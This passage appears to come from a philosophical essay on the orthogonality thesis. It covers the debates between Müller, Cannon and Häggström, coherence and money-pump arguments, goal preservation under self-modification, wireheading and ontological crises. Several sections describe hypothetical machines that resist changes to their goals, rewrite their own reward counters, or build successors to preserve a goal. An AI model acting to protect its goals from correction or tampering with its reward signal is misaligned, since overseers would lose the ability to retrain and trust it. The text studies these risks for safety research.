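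The first premise is about what they call general intelligence, and it treats a superintelligence as a mind that far surpasses us in virtually every field. The second is about what they call instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find good means to a given end. If we use the general sense in both premises, the second looks false to them, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a mind that surpasses people should be able to as well. If we use the instrumental sense in both, the first looks doubtful. AlphaGo is superhuman at the board game Go but poses no threat, since it has no information about the world beyond the board.

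To become dangerous, a Go machine would have to look beyond the board. It might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of these things could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose the battle to win the war.

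The example of the general who gives up a battle doesn't quite show someone giving up a final goal. She still wants to win the war, so she has dropped an instrumental goal and kept her final one. A paperclip maximiser would do the same if it closed a factory to make room for a better one. The example of an adult who lets a child win at chess has the same weakness, because the adult presumably wanted the child to have fun all along.

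A stronger argument is that people sometimes revise even their deepest goals. This shows that a general intelligence can do so, but not that every general intelligence would, or that greater intelligence causes the change.

### Which thoughts become accessible?

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. But a paperclip maximiser wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and the standard it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its current goal. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises the same difficulty about any system meant to learn its final values, because it seems to need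 a further standard to judge one value against another.

This kind of reply doesn't have to depend on relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other, though Müller and Cannon suspect that it does. The machine may have no standard except its own even if a better one exists. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online discussion of their paper, one participant describes himself as very much a moral realist but still accepts the orthogonality thesis. He grants that the machine could discover that making paperclips is wrong, and asks how this would change its behavior.

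Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a machine could have a thought. A proposition is weakly accessible to the machine if it can consider whether the proposition is true, and strongly accessible if it can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, so all the moral thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list are weakly accessible to it. But greater intelligence can make a proposition no longer strongly accessible. In his example, a fool might conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, but a superintelligence would not, because the claim is false.

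Whether greater intelligence would lead the Go machine to accept a moral proposition therefore depends on whether the proposition is true, which depends on what it means. One proposition on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the number of Go games the machine wins, this is false, and the machine will be too intelligent to believe it. If it means the balance of pleasure over suffering, the proposition may well be true and the machine can work that out, but it has no reason to care. A third case would help Müller and Cannon, in which "negative utility" means objectively bad and recognising this would move the machine to act.

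Häggström concedes that this third case would defeat much of his argument. It requires three premises, which he collectively calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order": moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. He is sceptical of this combination but doesn't claim to have refuted it.

Häggström also concedes that one of his earlier defences of the thesis is partly circular, which matters more for the thesis's status than his first concession. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems are more valuable. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He now admits that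 this answer has "a bit of circularity", since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending.

The admission is right, and it brings back the triviality charge. If we call something a final goal only if the agent would keep it however intelligent it became, then intelligence can never remove a final goal, by definition. For the no-bound reply to say more than that, we have to identify the machine's goal first, from how it plans now, and then ask whether more intelligence would change it. The reply could then be false for some machines.

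Greater intelligence might also rule out certain goals without leading every mind to the same one. A participant in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both grow steadily more intelligent. They might give up some of their opinions as they do. But each favours one country because of where he was born, and it isn't obvious what either could learn that would make him switch sides. If both did have to give up nationalism at some level of intelligence, we would want to know which discovery made them do so.

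### Thick intelligence

Some philosophers would say that a paperclip maximiser isn't really intelligent. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) treat intelligence as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. They argue that when we call behaviour intelligent, we are partly saying that it is desirable, so anyone who defines or measures intelligence has to make choices about what is valuable. If intelligence in this sense includes the ability to judge whether goals are worth pursuing, a machine devoted to paperclips lacks some of it.

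Yudkowsky answers the purely verbal version of this objection by arguing that a machine able to build Dyson spheres is just as powerful whatever we call it. Bostrom gives a similar reason for his thin definition. He wants to know what different kinds of system would do, and a system could fail many philosophical standards and still have a great deal of influence on the world.

However, this answer assumes that the powerful machine exists. Someone who believes in thick intelligence might make a causal claim as well as a verbal one. They might say that a mind unable to judge its own ends would be worse at choosing means, and would never get as far as building Dyson spheres. Refusing to call the machine intelligent doesn't answer that claim. To support it, the critic would have to name a problem that the paperclip maximiser's goal would stop it from solving. Dung thinks any successful attack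 on the thesis must likewise show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

The thick sense of intelligence also limits what defenders of the orthogonality thesis can infer. A forecast that machines will soon surpass us at everything is not about paperclip maximisers if "everything" includes wisdom about ends. *Architectural Wisdom* tries to separate intelligence from wisdom, pointing out that "if intelligence implied wisdom, orthogonality would be false." That is true, but it doesn't support the thesis, because a critic who thinks intelligence does imply wisdom will conclude that orthogonality is false.

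### Could a brilliant mind believe that 2 + 2 = 5?

If the arguments for the orthogonality thesis are sound, perhaps similar arguments would show that a brilliant mind could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. A machine with that belief would order two coils of wire, then two more, and plan as if it had ordered five. It seems absurd that a brilliant mind could believe this, so the arguments would prove too much.

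Yudkowsky runs the test on his own arguments. The results are mixed.

| Argument for the thesis | Does it work equally well for 2 + 2 = 5? |
|---|---|
| There are so many possible minds that some must want paperclips | Yes. Some must also get their sums wrong, though they may be feeble |
| Every preference has a cause, and a different cause would produce a different preference | Yes. The same is true of beliefs about arithmetic |
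| Agents can answer questions of fact without judging what is worthwhile | No. Arithmetic is needed to answer questions of fact |
| A paperclip maximiser has as much reason to do good science as anyone else | No. A mistake in arithmetic would spoil the science |
| A paperclip maximiser would not choose to stop wanting paperclips | Only in a loose version |
| We can write down designs that work with any goal we choose | No. There is no obvious design that works with any answer to 2 + 2 |

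The first two arguments support only the ultraweak form of the thesis, in which some mind has the goal, even if it pursues that goal badly. The others support a stronger form, although the one about science won't persuade critics who doubt that a paperclip maximiser could be efficient.

The loose version of the fifth argument would make every belief as secure as every goal. If you think the sky is green, you wouldn't want to become someone who thinks it is blue, because you would expect that person to be wrong. But a sensible agent who thinks the sky is probably green still has a reason to look up, and will change its mind when it does. A paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to let an observation decide whether it keeps wanting paperclips, since it wouldn't expect this to produce more of them.

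An agent can want paperclips without believing anything false. Even if its goal is ridiculous, it has reason to correct its arithmetic, because it has to count, but it has no such reason to correct the goal unless it wants paperclips only because it believes they are worth wanting. Some human goals do seem to depend on a belief of that kind. A man who has devoted his life to his family's honour may lose interest in it once he concludes that honour is worth nothing, and if he is right, one could say that he gave up the goal by becoming wiser. Critics of the thesis would have to show that the goals of every highly intelligent mind must depend on such beliefs. This does not appear to be true of a machine that simply carries out whichever plan it predicts will make the most paperclips.

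## Do incoherent or impossible goals count against the thesis?

People spent centuries trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 a mathematician proved that this is impossible. Some of those people were very intelligent, so an intelligent agent can have a goal that nobody can achieve. For each of the difficult goals below, we therefore need to ask separately whether an intelligent agent could have the goal and whether the agent could achieve it.

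### An even and odd number of apples

Yudkowsky gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. This goal contradicts itself, so no amount of intelligence or money would help achieve it.

It is less clear whether an agent could have the goal of making a number both even and odd. Suppose a machine assigns a utility of 1 to any outcome where that happens and 0 to every other outcome. Every possible outcome gets 0. A machine that understood this would have no reason to prefer one action over another, so the goal would play no part in its planning.

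A contradictory goal can still guide an agent that has not noticed the contradiction. Armstrong mentions the goal of disproving modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "the street is wet" from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet". An intelligent machine would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. Even if it thought it had only a one in a million chance of success, it would have reason to try, because it would value nothing else. It would lose that reason only if it became certain that the task was impossible.

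### Controlling a hash of the universe

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of bits. SHA-512, for example, produces 512 bits, and changing a single bit of the data scrambles the whole output. No known method of finding an input that gives a particular output is much better than trying inputs one after another.

Yudkowsky's example of a hopeless goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. Getting one zero would take about 2^512 tries on average, or 1.3 × 10^154. A computer that made 10^18 tries a second would need about 4 × 10^128 years, even if it could measure and rearrange the universe for each try.

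This goal is not contradictory, since some possible state of the universe may well have a hash of zero. The difficulty still comes from the goal itself, because workers hired by rich aliens to achieve it would find it just as hard. A machine could have the goal and pursue it intelligently, perhaps by building faster computers and looking for a flaw in SHA-512, but it would almost certainly never succeed.

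### Goals that don't fit

Armstrong describes goals that take five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult. Such goals might be achievable, but they are hard to combine with an agent of limited size and speed. Greater skill at planning would not cause this problem, and a larger memory or faster lookup would reduce it.

Even when a goal fits in an agent's memory, the agent may have reason to shorten it. Bostrom points out that storing part of a utility function can use resources that would serve the goal better elsewhere. Suppose a paperclip machine's goal includes a long clause about how to count clips made of frozen mercury. Deleting the clause would free enough memory to make 50 more clips a year. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the clause will matter, and if it does, having it will be worth 2,000 clips. Keeping the clause therefore gains the machine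 an average of 2 clips a year and loses it 50, so its present goal gives it a reason to delete the clause.

### Proving what a cleverer self could not

The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, as long as a program could list the axioms. The statement is roughly "These axioms do not prove this statement," which would be false if the axioms did prove it. If we treat a reasoner as such a set of axioms, there is also a statement of this kind that it cannot prove while remaining consistent. A different reasoner with more axioms might be able to prove it.

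Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. He does not explain why this is impossible, but the reasoning is presumably as follows. Suppose the agent is at level 1, and its more intelligent self, at level 2, could prove everything the agent can prove and more. The level 2 self can't prove its own Gödel statement, so the level 1 agent can't prove that statement either. If the agent raises itself to level 2, its goal is then to prove the Gödel statement of its level 3 self, which it can't do for the same reason.

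Wanting to prove a Gödel statement and becoming more intelligent are each unproblematic, but combining them creates an obstacle because the goal refers to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong puts the goal of becoming less intelligent in the same category, although the difficulty there is how long the combination could last. Still, an agent could have the Gödel goal and work on it in vain, like the people who tried to square the circle.

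If the thesis is only about which goals an agent could have, the oversized goals are the clearest exceptions, and Bostrom's "more or less" already allows for some of them. The hash and the Gödel statement matter more for versions like Yudkowsky's, which require the agent to be good at achieving its goal.

### The money pump

Circular preferences are harder to classify. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It has A and 100 units of money, and it will pay up to 5 units for anything it prefers to what it has.

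| Offer, at a price of 1 unit | The agent then has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Swap A for C | C | 99 |
| Swap C for B | B | 98 |
| Swap B for A | A | 97 |

The agent has paid 3 units to get back to where it started. If the offers continue, it will have 1 unit left after 33 rounds. No utility function over A, B and C fits these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

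This sequence, called a money pump, works only if someone keeps making offers and the agent is willing to pay. If the agent gets only the first offer, it pays 1 unit for something it prefers and has lost nothing by its own standards. An agent with the same preferences that never spent money on swaps would keep its 100 units.

The agent must also lack foresight. Suppose it knows that it will get these three offers in this order, and that refusing one ends the series. It can reason backwards from the third offer, which it would accept, ending up with A and 97 units. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between that outcome and keeping C with 99 units. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse. So at the first offer it is choosing between A with 100 units and C with 99. It accepts, then refuses the second offer, having paid only once. Philosophers have devised other sequences meant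 to exploit even agents that know every offer in advance.

### When nobody exploits the mistake

Incoherent beliefs can also lose an agent money. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost £1.20, but they pay only £1 whether or not it rains.

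Bostrom does not think the risk of losing bets gives agents a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. Agents that don't expect to meet "savvy bookies", or that have a policy of not betting, have little to lose from leaving some inconsistencies in place, and doing so saves them mental effort.

His remark also applies to some circular preferences. If a paperclip machine has circular preferences about three shades of grey paint, and nobody offers to repaint its factory, it will lose nothing because of them. Human goals can be inconsistent too, as Bostrom says, and this hasn't stopped people from being intelligent.

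However, an agent with circular preferences can sometimes waste its resources without a bookie to exploit it. Suppose A, B and C are campsites, and each move between them uses 1 unit of fuel. An agent that didn't look ahead would drive from one to the next until it ran out of fuel. Circular preferences about its main goal would also interfere with its planning. Whichever of the three outcomes it chose, it would prefer another, so it would need a further rule to settle on a plan. By contrast, an agent with the wrong probability for rain can still calculate which plan looks best. Bostrom's remark is therefore a better defence of cycles among an agent's minor preferences than of cycles in its main goal.

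### Must a capable agent be able to compare everything?

People who argue that a very intelligent machine would have to maximise expected utility often say that any other agent would needlessly lose something it values, as the victim of a money pump does. If they are right, high capability rules out far more than circular preferences.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four conditions. One of them, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) cites the mathematician Robert Aumann's remark that completeness is perhaps the most questionable of the four.

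The philosopher Elliott Thornley explains why in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make you prefer that pot. If the extra dollar doesn't make you prefer the egg to the album, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap as indifference, because it would have to assign the album the same number as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, even though you prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

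Thornley examined the theorems that people cite and found that none of them proves what people claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about agents losing things they value. The complete class theorem is about agents that choose worse strategies than they could have, but it assumes completeness. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four conditions, but his arguments for the three conditions other than completeness assume that completeness holds.

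In the argument for completeness itself, you start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. You had no preference against either swap, but you have lost a dollar. Thornley replies that your preferences didn't require you to make both swaps either. You could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, you would then refuse the egg alone. He argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness without ever requiring it to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them. The agent would also have to remember what it had turned down.

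A commenter answered with a small theorem that if an agent puts a price on every swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but said it rules out only cycles. The commenter had already acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness. By the end they agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or merely left an assumption unstated.

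John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them in. They picture such an agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any change of topping.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

If they have mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a change to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose over 100 evenings they have mushroom 40 times, anchovy 30 and pepperoni 30. They then sign a contract under which each randomly gives up his veto on some evenings, so that 20 evenings move from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. They now have mushroom 20 times, anchovy 30 and pepperoni 50. John's average utility rises from 2.0 to 2.2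 and David's from 1.9 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like these in their preferences will tend to commit themselves to more complete ones. They present this as an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous one, and admit that it is odd for John and David to ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign contracts.

Thornley replied in a comment that *Why Not Subagents?* covers only one way of choosing, a "myopic veto rule", and that agents with gaps in their preferences could use a better one. Sami Petersen worked out such a rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The agent looks ahead at its available plans, sets aside any that are worse than another, and chooses any remaining plan that was not worse than another at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule and reason backwards avoid sure losses, even when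 the outcome is uncertain.

Petersen also considers whether the agent would gradually lose its gaps as it made choices. He compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. He accepts that some gaps may close when the agent meets options it had never thought of, but he proves a limit on how many.

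A critic commented on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that under the rule, the agent still loses its preference gaps, only earlier, when it picks its plan. The objection has some merit, since an agent that sticks to a plan acts from then on much like one that preferred it. But the gap still affected the original choice. Unlike this mule, one that preferred hay would have given up something small to get hay instead of water.

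Nobody has shown that every capable agent must have complete preferences, although Wentworth and Lorell identify a pressure towards completeness on some agents. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many decision theorists require only that any gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled in coherently. Gaps may still be a problem, because *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that an agent with enough of them must break one of two plausible rules. The first is that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y instead. The second is that it prefers one gamble to another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second.

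The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design an AI that would let people shut it down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for giving up completeness. It objects that developers usually collect data on human preferences by making people choose between two answers, without letting them say that they can't compare the two.

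Whether capable agents must have complete preferences matters less for the orthogonality thesis. A paperclip maximiser's preferences are already complete, because it can compare any two outcomes by how many paperclips they contain. A completeness requirement would limit the form of a capable agent's preferences, but it would not determine what the agent ranks highest.

### What the exclusions leave

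Yudkowsky's reply to Geraschenko, that the thesis doesn't need to cover circular preferences, seems to apply also to the apples, the hash, the oversized goals and the Gödel statement. He wants the thesis mainly to show that people could build a nice AI, but that they could also try and fail, and the AI would not then become nice by itself.

Yudkowsky's second conclusion is well supported, because it needs only some bad goals to remain. The first needs one particular and probably complicated kind of goal, so an exclusion could more easily affect it. If human values contain cycles, a machine with exactly those values would be excluded. Developers would have to aim for a version without the cycles, and people might disagree about how to remove them. A nice AI would still be possible, but the exclusion would not be quite as harmless as Yudkowsky suggests.

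Geraschenko still expected further limits on goals, and in the discussion under Yudkowsky's article he used circular preferences to show how one could arise. An agent that can rewrite itself may try to preserve its preferences, but if they are circular, preserving them could limit how powerful it becomes. Other preferences may have similar defects that are harder to see.

Incoherent or impossible goals may count against the thesis, but those found so far seem to be weak evidence that ordinary goals are excluded too. Each has an identifiable defect, such as a contradiction or an enormous length, and none of the exclusions depends on whether the goal is worthwhile. Making paperclips has none of the known defects. Similarly, learning that x = x + 1 has no solution should make us expect that some other equations have none, but it shouldn't make us doubt that 2x = 6 has one. The comparison favours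 the thesis a little too much, because we can solve 2x = 6 and nobody has designed an efficient paperclip maximiser.

### Exceptions made in advance

Exceptions weaken the thesis more if its defenders add them only when they meet a problem. Armstrong avoids this by including his two exceptions in the thesis from the start, but his arguments don't cover every remaining goal. His argument about idealised agents covers only goals that someone can measure, and his argument about machines of human ability covers goals that people can understand.

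There is a reason to exclude circular preferences that doesn't depend on what intelligent agents turn out to be like, although this exclusion looks more suspicious because Geraschenko heard about it only when he asked. If aliens offered to pay us for satisfying the preferences in the table above, we wouldn't know whether to deliver A, B or C, because each is worse than one of the others. Yudkowsky also says that his stronger arguments, unlike the one about the number of possible minds, never supported circular preferences.

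Suppose researchers learned to build highly intelligent machines with many different goals, but every machine they tried to make count sand either stopped pursuing that goal or never became highly intelligent, and they eventually proved that no design could do better. If a defender then said that counting sand had never been a proper goal, that would make the thesis trivial. Counting sand is short to describe, consistent and achievable, so it meets every condition that defenders have stated in advance. One such failure might still be compatible with "more or less any final goal", but if the same proof covered a large category of ordinary goals, the thesis would be false.

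## Which goals would survive learning and self-modification?

An intelligent machine might have a pointless goal at first, then lose it as it learned more, rewrote its own program or built a more capable successor. An agent is reflectively stable if it would keep its goal even when it could inspect and rewrite itself.

An intelligent agent that kept a goal for only a week would be enough to show that the combination of intelligence and that goal is logically possible, but Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis and the practical warning about paperclip maximisers both depend on the goal lasting.

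### Gandhi's pill

Suppose you offer Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He knows that taking it would lead him to commit murders, which he doesn't want, so he refuses. He might be delighted with his new desires after taking it, but he has to make the choice using his present values. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to turn itself into a philanthropist, since a philanthropist would make fewer paperclips.

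Omohundro (2008) had already argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom thinks this motive, which he limits to final goals, is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to prevent the deletion of one copy, as long as another copy pursues the same goal.

The argument works only if Gandhi knows what the pill does, can refuse it, and cares about what happens afterwards. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible before midnight has no reason to refuse a change to its goals that takes effect at one in the morning. A machine may also be unable to refuse, since developers can retrain it without its consent.

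The physicist Max Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, finds the argument plausible but asks what evidence there is for it. He notes that children don't keep their childhood goals as they become more intelligent. He also sees hints that more intelligent people are more inclined to change their goals in response to what they learn, though he gives no figures. But children can't choose to fix their goals in place, so the comparison is better evidence about minds that simply grow than about minds that can edit themselves.

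Bostrom suggests that people let their goals drift partly because they don't know exactly what their goals are. He also gives a harder case, in which someone decides to have a child and predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they don't like children now. This person seems to knowingly change their own goals, as if by taking a pill. But perhaps they already want to become someone who loves a child, or they want the experience of being a parent and accept the change that comes with it.

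Gandhi's reasoning gives an agent a reason to protect its goal, but the agent could still rationally risk losing it. Suppose an upgrade would double a paperclip machine's output but has a 10% chance of scrambling its goal, after which it would never make another clip. The machine's expected output with the upgrade is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times its present output, so it accepts. If it gets ten such offers in a row and accepts each one while it still wants paperclips, its expected output rises to 1.8^10, or about 357 times the original. The chance that it still wants paperclips at the end is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

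### Trusting a successor

A more careful machine would check each upgrade first. Researchers have studied this problem by trying to design "tiling" agents, each of which would build a successor with the same goal, like identical tiles covering a floor. They want to prove that such an agent would have good reason to approve of its successors. This is difficult because the agent can't check a cleverer successor's decisions one by one; if it could work them all out in advance, it would hardly need the successor.

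Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule. If the machine could show that the successor will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true, it could conclude that the successor's actions will serve the goal. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that axioms rich enough for arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove P, then P is true" only when they can prove P itself. So if the machine and its successor use the same axioms, the machine can establish that the successor's proofs are reliable only for conclusions the machine itself has already proved.

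The machine could trust a successor with weaker axioms. If we add to a set of axioms the statement that everything provable from them is true, we can prove from the enlarged set that the original axioms are trustworthy, but not that the enlarged set is. A machine that starts with ten such additions can build a successor with nine, which can build one with eight. After ten generations no additions are left. Each successor is in this respect a weaker reasoner than its builder, whereas self-improvement is supposed to make reasoning stronger.

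A machine devoted to curing malaria would face the same obstacle. This obstacle makes it harder for an agent to be sure that its goal will last, whatever the goal is, so it gives us no reason to think that a goal of being kind is more stable than a goal of making paperclips.

Yudkowsky describes extremely slow agent designs from early 2017 that could reason about themselves, remain stable when they did so, and handle uncertainty about mathematics, which lets an agent act on claims it hasn't proved. All of them leave the designer free to choose the utility function. The simplest idealised agents can't modify themselves, so the argument from those agents doesn't show whether self-reflection would push every agent towards one particular goal. The reflective designs are evidence that it wouldn't, at least for agents with enormous computing power.

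*Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, is less encouraging. Such an agent needs to trust its future goals and reasoning to make long-term plans. Our main theory of how a single agent persists while it learns is Bayesian updating, which AIXI applies to its full list of hypotheses. But an agent much smaller than the world can't hold that many detailed hypotheses, and agents that learn in other ways "tend to get into wars with their future selves", like someone who expects to overspend on Saturday and gives her bank card to a friend on Friday.

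These difficulties apply to every goal, but Christiano has raised one that would affect only some. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano gives a significant probability to the idea that only some goals can be stable under reflection in powerful machines with limited computing, though it isn't his leading hypothesis. This might be because a machine that retrains parts of itself can adequately supervise the results only when its goal is about what it senses. In that case, a machine might keep a desire for a high reading on a counter but lose a desire for people to flourish. This would be a real limit on goals, and a worrying one, because it might rule out the ones we would most like to build in.

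### Goals that undermine themselves

Some agents would choose to change their final goals because of what they already want. For example, a machine whose final goal is to become compassionate can succeed only by acquiring new final goals. An agent can also have a reason to edit its goals to save storage space. A machine that makes paperclips might delete a clause about clips made of frozen mercury for this reason.

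A mind that urgently wants to be stupid may keep that goal to the end and lose its intelligence instead.

We can predict all these changes from the content of the goal and how scarce memory is. Greater intelligence may help the agent notice a reason to change, but it doesn't create that reason.

### Rewriting the counter

Suppose a paperclip machine keeps a running total of its clips in a memory cell and discovers that it can write any number there. If it enters a trillion and stops making clips, it has "wireheaded". One might say its goal changed from making clips to having a large number in the cell.

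Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, think that if a clip-making machine rewrites the cell that stores its clip count, we were wrong about its goal. A machine that wanted clips would leave the cell alone, because rewriting it wouldn't produce any more clips. A machine that rewrites it must have wanted a large number all along, and made clips only because it hadn't yet found an easier way to get one. This fits with Omohundro's view, since he expects almost all systems to protect both their utility functions and the devices that measure their utility.

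If we could use this explanation after any change of goal, it would be as circular as Häggström's earlier claim that a paperclip maximiser that came to prefer ecosystems had never been a paperclip maximiser. To avoid this, we need to tell in advance whether a machine wants clips or a large number on its counter. We could, for example, introduce a fault that makes the counter count every clip twice. A machine that wants clips has reason to repair the fault, because a false total spoils its planning, while a machine that wants a large number has reason to leave it alone. This test might give no clear result for some machines, perhaps because clips and the count had always gone together while they were learning. Such a machine's goal was never definite enough to settle which of the two it wanted, so the goal neither changed nor was secretly about the number.

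*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that a machine that only maximises reward may take over its own reward signal. It also suggests that such a machine may never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. If so, that would be a weakness of one design, and it leaves open the possibility that a machine with a good model of itself could have reward as its goal.

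Tegmark fears that an intelligent machine that understood itself might find the goal we gave it banal and turn against it. He compares this to people's use of contraceptives, which continues even among those who understand that evolution shaped them to leave as many descendants as possible. But most people who use contraceptives never had the goal of maximising their descendants. As Tegmark points out, evolution gave them a desire for sex, and they have kept that desire. His example is a good reason to worry that developers will fail to give a machine the goal they intend, but it is much weaker evidence that an intelligent agent would discard a goal it already had.

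### When the world contains no phlogiston

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston into the air. Imagine a machine from that time whose goal is to remove as much phlogiston as possible from the air in a room. It then learns that phlogiston doesn't exist and that burning uses up oxygen. It might decide that every outcome scores zero, as it would with a self-contradictory goal. Or it might remember that chemists used to call oxygen "dephlogisticated air", and start pumping oxygen into the room.

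Peter de Blanc calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the agent's model of what the world contains. His example is a machine that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, so it has to work out what its goal now means.

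De Blanc proposed a method for carrying a utility function from an old model to a new one when both models are simple. For each state in the new model, a translation gives the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. To find the translation, a program searches for two mappings, one in each direction, that make the models match as closely as possible in what each action leads to and what the agent would see.

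He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. He ran the program ten times from random starting points, and the best translation it found was roughly as follows.

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
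|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new right-hand square gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But that goal was easy to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four old squares. The same translation gives the five new squares utilities of 0, 0, about 0.5, 1 and 0, so the agent would go to the fourth. The old third square was next to the right end, like the new fourth square, but it was also two steps from the left end, like the new third square. It isn't obvious that the agent's old goal favours either new square.

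De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He notes that an agent like AIXI, whose goal concerns only its own inputs, avoids the problem because its possible inputs stay the same whatever it believes about the world. But he finds this unsatisfactory, since we build machines to change the world and an input is only a stand-in for the change we want.

Tegmark imagines a machine whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then discovers that there are no souls. He thinks any goal based on our present understanding could likewise turn out to be undefined, including "maximize the meaningfulness of human life". In his view, the only goals we could program now that are guaranteed to stay well defined are about physical quantities, such as the universe's computing capacity or the fraction of matter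 in the form of a particular organism. He doesn't know of one that is also desirable.

More intelligent agents are more likely to make such discoveries, so this is the best argument that intelligence can remove a goal. But a goal can survive such a discovery even if nothing guarantees that it will. Physicists found that tables are mostly empty space, and people went on wanting tables. The goal of making paperclips would probably survive new physics in the same way. Bostrom treats a change of ontology as a reason for an agent to represent its goal differently, which needn't mean giving the goal up. A machine that thought there was even a slight chance that souls exist could keep trying to save them, like the machine that set out to disprove modus ponens.

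The goals most at risk are those that depend on something false, and these aren't necessarily the pointless ones. If Tegmark is right, new discoveries are more likely to undermine a machine's goal of promoting the meaningfulness of life than a goal of making paperclips.

*Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, by Häggström, discusses Tegmark's challenge along with self-referential contradictions, moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. It finds these criticisms far from conclusive, but says they justify some caution about predicting what a superintelligence would want. That seems fair for ontological crises, since nobody has shown that ordinary goals would stop making sense as an agent learned more, or found a general method for translating them.

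### A promise worth keeping

Miller and colleagues concentrate on a different reason for changing a goal, which is that other agents may treat a machine better if it wants something else. They give three conditions that probably cover most cases:

1. The machine expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it adopts a new one.
2. It cares how other agents will interact with it.
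3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

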